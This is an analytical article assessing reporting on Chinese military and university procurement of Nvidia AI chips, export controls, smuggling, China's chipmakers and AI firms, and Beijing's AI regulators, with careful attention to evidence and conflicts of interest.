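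In January 2024, a unit of the Cyberspace Force, which handles cyberwarfare, issued a procurement notice for A100 servers that could run hashcat, a password-cracking program. Other units wanted Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so that the purchase would look domestic. Costello identified 374 suppliers, from large publicly traded distributors to one-person firms that existed only to bid for one buyer on the Entity List. Some suppliers had switched from trading food to selling AI chips in a day.

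Some units rented computing power instead of buying chips. The PLA's logistics force gave Paratera, a Chinese computing company, a contract worth 20 million yuan (about $2.8 million) for time on its machines. The chips stay in a commercial data centre and the military sends its work there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. The remote-access rule of November 2026 would not obviously help, because the Bureau of Industry and Security aimed it at data centres in third countries.

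### Whether the chips arrived

WireScreen announced these findings under a headline that the PLA "has been acquiring" American chips. A request shows that a unit wanted a chip, and an award shows that a supplier agreed to provide it, but neither shows that the chip arrived. Ana Swanson and Tripp Mickle made this point in The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says* (2026). Costello nevertheless told them that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military.

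Savannah Billman's article in The Wire China was more careful than the sister company's announcement. She wrote that the PLA "sought" the chips and that the records do not show whether it received them. One of her examples was Sitonholy, a Tianjin company that was then an Nvidia "elite partner". In 2022 it won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply data-processing accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. No record shows that it delivered them. In 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned Sitonholy for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. The sanction makes delivery more plausible but does not prove that it happened under this contract.

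Some of the purchase requests in Costello's own research failed. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a military research centre on the Entity List, had to repost some notices after the 2022 and 2023 controls because its purchases had fallen through. He told the Times that the controls introduced "a lot of friction" and slowed the military down, but that the military adapted in about a year by lowering its technical requirements and using less conspicuous suppliers.

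Military units would be unlikely to keep awarding these contracts for years if suppliers never fulfilled them, so some of the chips very probably arrived. But these records don't show how many, and "irrefutably" is too strong. The evidence that buyers had trouble getting the equipment is stronger, since a buyer has little reason to repost a notice for something it has already received.

McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, searched PLA procurement documents separately. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, they reported hundreds of requests for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, including one from a military laboratory in May 2025 for sixteen H100s. They favour strict controls, and some designers of Biden's controls had worked at the same centre, but their conclusion was more modest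 than Costello's. They wrote that they could not assess from the documents how much American hardware the PLA uses, and that many notices require domestic technology.

Their work supports WireScreen's finding that the demand is real, but it relies on the same kind of document, so it cannot establish whether the chips arrived.

### Nvidia's reply

Nvidia disputes that the purchases matter. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more, far beyond anything the PLA requested. In a statement to the magazine, the company called it "silly" to suggest that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs". It said China has enough domestic chips for all its military applications, "with millions to spare".

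The argument about scale is a good one against the claim that the PLA is training leading AI models on chips bought through public notices. It is less relevant to cracking passwords or simulating weapons, for which a few servers can be useful. Nvidia's figure of "a few dozen" also looks low given that there are more than 540 records and a single laboratory asked for sixteen chips. It could still be right if few suppliers delivered.

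Domestic chips are an alternative. The Jamestown Foundation, an American policy group, found that the PLA has awarded contracts to companies that advertise their use of Huawei's AI chips. But units keep asking for Nvidia's chips by name, even though Chinese regulations encourage the military to buy domestic products, which suggests that domestic chips don't meet every military need.

The PLA can also benefit from American chips it never owns. McFaul and Bresnick found military requests for systems that use models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other Chinese companies, and many of those models were trained on American-designed chips. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, flight-path analysis and image comparison. If the PLA benefits mainly through such models, the number of chips in military procurement records is a poor measure of how much American hardware helps it.

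### Nvidia's partners and their customers

Writing for The Wire China in July 2026, Noah Berman compared Nvidia's public directory of more than 120 Chinese partners with WireScreen's procurement records. At least 23 partners had won bids since 2022 to supply organisations that were on the Entity List or had military ties. Their customers included five of the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that send many graduates to defence companies. The average contract was worth about $250,000.

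Berman counted a contract if the buyer was on the Entity List or belonged to a sanctioned defence contractor, or if the official data concealed the buyer's name, which usually indicates a sensitive state body. He did not require the contract to include Nvidia products, and most of the records do not reveal how the buyer would use the goods. Some records do mention the chips. Amax, a server company in Suzhou with a Taiwanese parent, won a bid worth about $480,000 to supply Nanjing University of Science and Technology with servers whose chips matched Nvidia's specifications. Shandong Yiran, another partner, told Berman that none of its military contracts included Nvidia products.

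Even a sale of Nvidia products to one of these universities may be legal. Companies in China can sell them some products that Nvidia makes outside the United States, if the products are not too powerful and contain few controlled parts. Georgetown analysts estimated in 2023 that at least 27 Nvidia products needed no licence for sale in China.

Large engineering universities also buy a lot of computers, so one would expect many resellers to sell to them. The study would be more informative about Nvidia's network if it compared Nvidia's partners with other Chinese computer suppliers. It is better evidence about Nvidia's checks on its partners than about the number of restricted chips reaching the military. Nvidia responded that any company may join the network and that joining "does not mean they receive products from us". It did not answer questions about how it vets its partners.

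### Tsinghua and other universities

A few weeks earlier, WireScreen (2026) had reported on 54 procurements by Tsinghua University, one of China's leading centres of AI research. Between November 2025 and May 2026, Tsinghua awarded contracts for Nvidia chips that included the A100, the H100 and the RTX 5090, a newer graphics card. WireScreen looked up the winning suppliers' owners, managers and other customers. Some suppliers were established AI companies, and others had only recently registered. Several had dealings with defence universities, military bodies or organisations on the Entity List.

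Barboza said that such hardware "continues to reach" Tsinghua but that "the larger story is the ecosystem behind it." His comment assumes the hardware was delivered, although his company, WireScreen, cautioned in the same announcement that the report does not conclude whether deliveries occurred or how suppliers obtained the equipment.

A supplier's business with a defence university also does not show that Tsinghua's chips went there. The network is useful for deciding which companies to investigate, and WireScreen's customers pay for that help.

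Other researchers, working without WireScreen's analysis, have also found universities buying restricted chips. In October 2026 Northwestern Polytechnical University, one of the Seven Sons, bought two H200s for 874,700 yuan, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026). A record on the university's website lists the seller and the price. The university's cybersecurity school had also rented servers with eight H200s each. Washington normally refuses H200 licences to organisations on the Entity List, and the university has been on the list since 2001. Reuters could not establish where the chips came from.

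C4ADS (2026), a research non-profit in Washington, counted at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, that Chinese universities and research institutes procured between July 2025 and January 2026. It also found 50 shipments of restricted chips in trade data, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Trade data are better evidence than procurement records that chips arrived, because they can show goods crossing borders, but they do not show whether any of the chips went to the military.

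The quantities in public notices are tiny compared with estimates of the whole trade. The Center for a New American Security estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024. The difference is partly because C4ADS could count only chips named in a document, and its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) explains that buyers often hide them inside large orders for many products. Procurement records can therefore identify particular buyers and suppliers, but they are a poor guide to the total.

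### WireScreen's customers and its interest in the rules

Barboza planned to sell a newsroom's research, but WireScreen now lists national security staff in federal agencies first among its customers, then defence contractors and multinationals. Its three advisers held senior posts at the CIA, the Pentagon and the federal cybersecurity agency. PR Newswire's *WireScreen* lists the venture capital firms Sequoia Capital and Harpoon Ventures among its investors. Welcome to the Jungle, a jobs website, records a $14 million funding round in May 2022 and another in November, though the two may be the same round entered twice.

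The Affiliates Rule is the clearest case of WireScreen's commercial interest in export controls. It gives exporters an "affirmative duty" to find out who owns their customers and makes them liable even for good-faith mistakes. When the bureau published the rule, it suggested that private vendors could help. Thea Kendler, a former Commerce official, told Chen that the government was shifting the burden to companies that were not ready for it. Barboza said of the rule that compliance teams need "comprehensive, timestamped chain-of-ownership analysis", which is what WireScreen sells. Competitors have the same incentive. Sayari's *The BIS Affiliates Rule (50% Rule) Is Suspended* (2025) urges companies to keep preparing for the rule and advertises a product for doing so.

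WireScreen also briefed the Trump administration and congressional staff on Costello's report while Congress was debating whether to limit Nvidia's sales. The company's commercial interest is a reason to be wary of its wording and totals, such as "has been acquiring" and a count of 20,000 that includes closed businesses. It casts less doubt on the records themselves, because the Chinese government published them and researchers with no stake in WireScreen's sales have found similar ones. Readers must request access to the full PLA and Tsinghua reports, so most will see only the summaries.

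The magazine has not consistently disclosed its connection to WireScreen. Chen's 2025 article on the Affiliates Rule called WireScreen "The Wire's sister company", but Billman's article about Costello's report did not mention the relationship. WireScreen describes the magazine as an affiliate on its website. The Times did not tell readers that WireScreen's chief executive had been one of its reporters. Nvidia had an obvious motive to raise WireScreen's commercial interest, but in the replies that the Times and the magazine printed, it argued only about the chips.

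## Reporting on China's chipmakers, AI companies and regulators

The magazine reports largely from abroad on the Chinese companies that want Nvidia's chips and on those trying to make replacements. Eliot Chen works in Toronto, and Noah Berman and Savannah Billman work in New York. Few American reporters remain in China. When Chen examined why in May 2026, The Wire China counted one New York Times reporter there, two from The Wall Street Journal and none from The Washington Post. The total was the lowest since the United States and China normalised relations in the 1970s.

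A reporter in Toronto can read a share prospectus, an American indictment or a Chinese regulation as well as one in Beijing, but will find it much harder to learn how many faulty chips a factory throws away or how an official applies a rule. The magazine's evidence is therefore best on publicly traded companies, which have to publish their accounts.

### Memory chips

AI data centres need a fast kind of memory called high-bandwidth memory. Demand for it is more than doubling each year, while supply grows by less than 20 percent. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, which dominate the market, have moved production to these more profitable chips and now make too few of the ordinary ones used in laptops and phones. Berman told The Wire China's podcast in May 2026 that memory prices had risen more than sevenfold in the year to February.

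The shortage gave an opening to two Chinese companies, Yangtze Memory and CXMT, which Berman described as state-owned. Yangtze Memory has about 11 percent of the world market for NAND, which keeps data when the power is off. CXMT has about 5 percent of the market for DRAM, a computer's working memory. Industry experts told Berman that the three leaders still had better technology, but in its latest quarterly filing Micron named both Chinese companies as competitors to worry about.

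Berman took his figures from the prospectus CXMT filed as it prepared to raise at least $4 billion on the Shanghai stock exchange. The company had sales of $7.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, eight times as much as a year earlier, and its profit rose more than seventeenfold. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for 97 percent of the sales.

Berman credited this growth largely to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, which gives Chinese companies incentives to buy at home. But higher prices could explain most of it. If CXMT's own prices rose sevenfold, it needed to sell only about 14 percent more chips to multiply its revenue by eight. The memory shortage could also help explain the high domestic share, since Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese companies were short of memory too and had reason to buy it wherever they could. CXMT's market share, which is still small, is a better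 measure of its progress.

Berman cited reports that Apple and Dell were also considering CXMT and Yangtze Memory as suppliers, although Washington has designated both as Chinese military companies. An executive at an electronics distributor told him that buyers worried about the political consequences but would take almost any memory they could get. A long contract would be riskier because American export controls limit the tools the two Chinese companies can buy, and it is unclear whether they can stay competitive without those tools.

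### Huawei and SMIC

The magazine's reporting is less informative about how many AI chips Huawei can make. Its January 2025 cover story on Huawei, taken from a book by Eva Dou, is about how the company first alarmed Washington (The Wire China, 2025). The earliest calls to restrict American technology sales to Huawei date from 2001. Readers need outside estimates for current production, and these vary considerably in quality.

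The most specific numbers come from AI Central (2026), a commentator's newsletter. Huawei began mass production of its Ascend 950PR chip in April 2026 and aimed to make 750,000 by year-end. It expected its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion. That would average $3 billion a quarter, more than the $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold in China in the third quarter. The 750,000 chips and $12 billion are Huawei's targets and don't show how many chips it has delivered.

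The newsletter also reported that SMIC planned to double its capacity for 7-nanometre chips in 2026 and was testing a 5-nanometre process. A smaller number means a newer generation with more circuits in the same area. SMIC uses older lithography machines for these chips, and the American controls were based on the assumption that such machines would not be good enough.

Taking SMIC's chips apart gives better evidence of its abilities. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, reported on a teardown of Huawei's latest flagship processor, which SMIC made with a 7-nanometre-class process. SMIC had again packed circuits more densely, but the chip was still much less efficient than foreign rivals' chips. Other engineers can repeat a teardown, so its findings don't depend on trusting Huawei, but it cannot show how many usable chips the factory produces.

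Many people who argue about the gap have an interest in the answer. Jensen Huang, who wanted to sell Nvidia's chips to China, said the country was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, rejected this in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* and argued that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. McGuire, who served in the administration that wrote the export controls, also saw signs that they were working.

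MERICS, a research institute further from the dispute, judged Chinese AI chips "neither as good nor as plentiful as Western ones" in *AI chip developed by Cambricon*. Beijing offers energy subsidies to data centres that use domestic chips, which need more electricity for the same work. The subsidy supports this judgement, since the government would have less reason to pay companies to use chips they already preferred.

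DeepSeek's experience suggests that the gap has narrowed for some uses. In 2025 SemiAnalysis reported that DeepSeek still ran most of its models on Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. By 2026 Huawei's 950PR was helping to run DeepSeek V4, according to AI Central, and ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had placed bulk orders for Ascend chips. Both developments are consistent with Huawei's chips being good enough to run finished models for customers, but the bulk orders do not show that the chips are good enough to train new models, which is harder.

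State support makes Huawei's real size hard to measure. Hmaidi found in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* that national and local governments strongly back the company and that it often operates under other companies' names. An estimate based only on Huawei's accounts would miss some of this activity.

The magazine has also covered a $138 billion state fund for "deep tech", according to Personal Learnings' *The Wire China*, an unofficial archive of newsletter summaries. The fund's size suggests Beijing's ambition, but not how much money chipmakers have received.

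### DeepSeek and the models that followed

In January 2025 a new model from DeepSeek, then little known abroad, alarmed American investors. By 27 January DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT on Apple's American App Store, and Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in a day, as CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts.

The magazine responded in early February with a who's who of Chinese AI. The Wire China (2025) described DeepSeek's model as "on par with its Western peers," although the company had built it at a fraction of the cost and with far less powerful chips. The magazine wrote that this had upended assumptions about America's lead, and asked whether other Chinese companies could do the same. Berman profiled more than 50 people who supplied the industry's ideas, funded it or regulated it.

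The same issue offered a different interpretation in an opinion article by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim of RAND. The Wire China's *The Next DeepSeek?* (2025), the newsletter that announced the issue, summarised their argument that computing power would still decide who led in the long run, and that DeepSeek's success was a reason to improve the export controls instead of giving up on them.

Rachel Cheung's March 2026 scorecard came closer to their view. She compared the two countries on energy, data centres, chips, models and applications, categories she took from Huang. She told The Wire China's podcast that her measures were imperfect and that people disagreed about what winning would mean.

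Cheung gave China the advantage in energy because it has added generating capacity very quickly, while America's has barely grown in a decade. But much of China's electricity is sold under fixed contracts, which can keep cheap power from reaching the data centres that need it. A scholar who had visited data centres advertised as green told her they still relied on coal.

The United States had the advantage in chips. Zhipu, a Chinese model developer, and ByteDance were struggling to keep their services stable because they lacked computing power. Chinese executives told a conference that they had just enough to serve customers and too little to train new models. The executives were asking the government for help, so they had reason to make the shortage sound severe. The unstable services are stronger evidence of a shortage, because a company gains nothing by letting down its customers. However,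 computing power was scarce worldwide, so US export controls can explain only part of the problem.

The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock* concluded that Chinese companies had shown they could keep up with OpenAI and Google. By December 2026 the strongest models were American, and the best Chinese models, which anyone can download and run, were some months behind. That gap is small enough to count as keeping up, but the Chinese models are no longer on par with the American ones.

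Smuggling has eased the shortage somewhat. In April 2026 Chen wrote about an American indictment of people at Super Micro, a California company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. Prosecutors allege that between 2024 and December 2025 a co-founder and others arranged the sale of $2.5 billion of servers to a company in South-East Asia, which sent them on to China. The defendants allegedly used a hairdryer to loosen the labels on the real machines and stuck the labels on dummies to fool inspectors. Chen told The Wire China's podcast that Super Micro's compliance staff had noticed the unusual orders and frozen them, but the co-founder pressed them to hurry.

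No court had tested these allegations when Chen reported them. If they are true, this one operation was far larger than anything visible in procurement notices, but still modest compared with legal trade. Nvidia's sales to China in a single quarter of 2026 almost equaled the alleged $2.5 billion, which covers whole servers, not only their chips. This somewhat supports Alan Estevez's view that smuggling is too small to meet Chinese companies' needs.

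### Money and foreign customers

Zhipu and its rival MiniMax sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Berman counted six AI and chip companies that had raised $3.6 billion there since New Year, according to Personal Learnings. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares then rose steeply. Cheung told The Wire China's podcast that they rose partly because investors had few other model companies to buy, and that the effect could fade as competitors such as Moonshot AI and StepFun went public.

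MiniMax sells aggressively overseas, while Zhipu concentrates on Chinese businesses and government bodies. Chinese developers' revenues were growing quickly but were still a fraction of their American competitors', and investors had begun to ask when revenue would cover the cost of research. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have raised revenue because they use much more computing than chatbots. A cheap new model from a competitor could push prices down again. DeepSeek's release had hurt American share prices in 2025, and Cheung thought the next such shock could hit Chinese companies as well.

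She found that some investors preferred equipment makers because they get paid whichever model succeeds. Victory Giant, a circuit-board maker in the southern city of Huizhou, supplies Nvidia, Microsoft and Tesla. Its shares in Shenzhen had tripled in a year, and in April 2026 it raised HK$20 billion in Hong Kong's largest listing of the year to that point. The export controls keep Nvidia's best chips from Chinese developers, yet a Chinese manufacturer profits when Nvidia sells them elsewhere. This arrangement is a small example of the mutual dependence that makes Barboza doubt full decoupling.

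Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents whose employees had left China for Singapore, for about $2 billion. China's commerce ministry moved to review the deal in January 2026, and Beijing had blocked it by May.

Berman compared Manus with TP-Link, an internet router maker that moved its headquarters from Shenzhen to California. TP-Link kept more than 13,000 employees in mainland China, and Texas sued it for allegedly hiding its Chinese ties. Berman told The Wire China's podcast that Chinese founders were caught "between a rock and a hard place", because they anger Beijing if they move too much of the business abroad and alarm Washington if they leave too much in China. Two companies are not many to generalise from, but the evidence for each case is good because both governments acted publicly.

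### A surveillance company and its carmaker

Chen found similar ties at Dahua, a Chinese maker of surveillance cameras. The United States, the European Union and several other countries have blacklisted it, accusing it of helping China watch and repress Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. The Pentagon also lists it as a contributor to China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

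Dahua and its founders also set up Leapmotor in 2015, an electric carmaker that built 600,000 vehicles in 2025. Chen reported in April 2026 that Leapmotor was discussing production at an idle Canadian factory owned by Stellantis, the maker of Chrysler and Fiat cars. Canada had just agreed to drop its 100 percent tariff on an annual quota of Chinese electric cars, starting at 49,000.

When Stellantis bought 21 percent of Leapmotor in 2023, Dahua sold its direct stake. Other connections remained, as Chen told The Wire China's podcast. Leapmotor's chairman is one of Dahua's founders, and several of Leapmotor's vice presidents used to work at Dahua. The two companies also developed a chip together for self-driving functions, the Lingxin 01, which is in many of Leapmotor's cars.

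A rule based on a blacklisted company's shareholdings, such as the suspended Affiliates Rule, would probably not cover Leapmotor because Dahua no longer holds a direct stake in it. Canadian officials would have to decide whether shared managers and a shared chip matter without a direct stake. Chen's findings are a reason to examine what data the cars collect and who can see it, but they are not evidence that Leapmotor passes data to Dahua. They also don't show how the blacklisting affected Dahua's sales.

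### The regulators

In *Meet China's AI Enforcers* (The Wire China, October 2026), Savannah Billman profiled the government bodies that manage China's use of AI. Several of them both promote and police the technology. Cheung noted that China's latest five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the 2021 plan.

Foreigners often struggle to tell apart the Chinese government bodies that handle AI policy. *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes what each one does. The Wire China interviewed Sheehan in 2023 about China's first rules for generative AI. He says the National Development and Reform Commission leads the AI Plus plan to spread AI through the economy and has an important role in decisions about computing power and data. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology handles industrial uses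 and does much of the technical work behind regulations, including testing and certification. The Ministry of Science and Technology has concentrated on long-term strategy since a reorganisation in 2023.

The Cyberspace Administration of China polices online content and leads AI regulation. It also oversees the committee that sets cybersecurity standards, which released the third version of its AI safety framework in September 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Since September 2025, AI-generated text, images, audio and video have had to carry a visible label or a hidden identifier.

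In September 2026 the administration published the results of a national campaign against AI misuse. Officials had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content and taken action against more than 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The campaign targeted false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and content that harms children.

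Companies do much of the checking for the regulator. Social media platforms expanded their databases of manipulated faces and cloned voices, and the companies behind chatbots such as Doubao and Qwen tightened their review of training data as well as output. Local officials in Beijing told platforms to get better at detecting banned material, while those in Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves.

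The Ministry of Public Security handles crime, including fraud that uses faked voices or faces, and helped to write the labelling rules. In the first half of 2026, police investigated more than 170 cases of people using AI to spread rumours online and dealt with more than 190 suspects, according to Xinhua's *China intensifies fight against AI-enabled crimes* (2026).

Xinhua, the state news agency, gets its figures from the regulators whose work they describe. Readers cannot tell from a count of removals whether misuse is falling unless they also know how much people posted. Chinese officials decide what counts as a rumour or false information, so the totals may include criticism of the government as well as scams. A reporter abroad can check whether a rule exists and when it took effect, but would need sources inside the platforms to find out what the companies delete.
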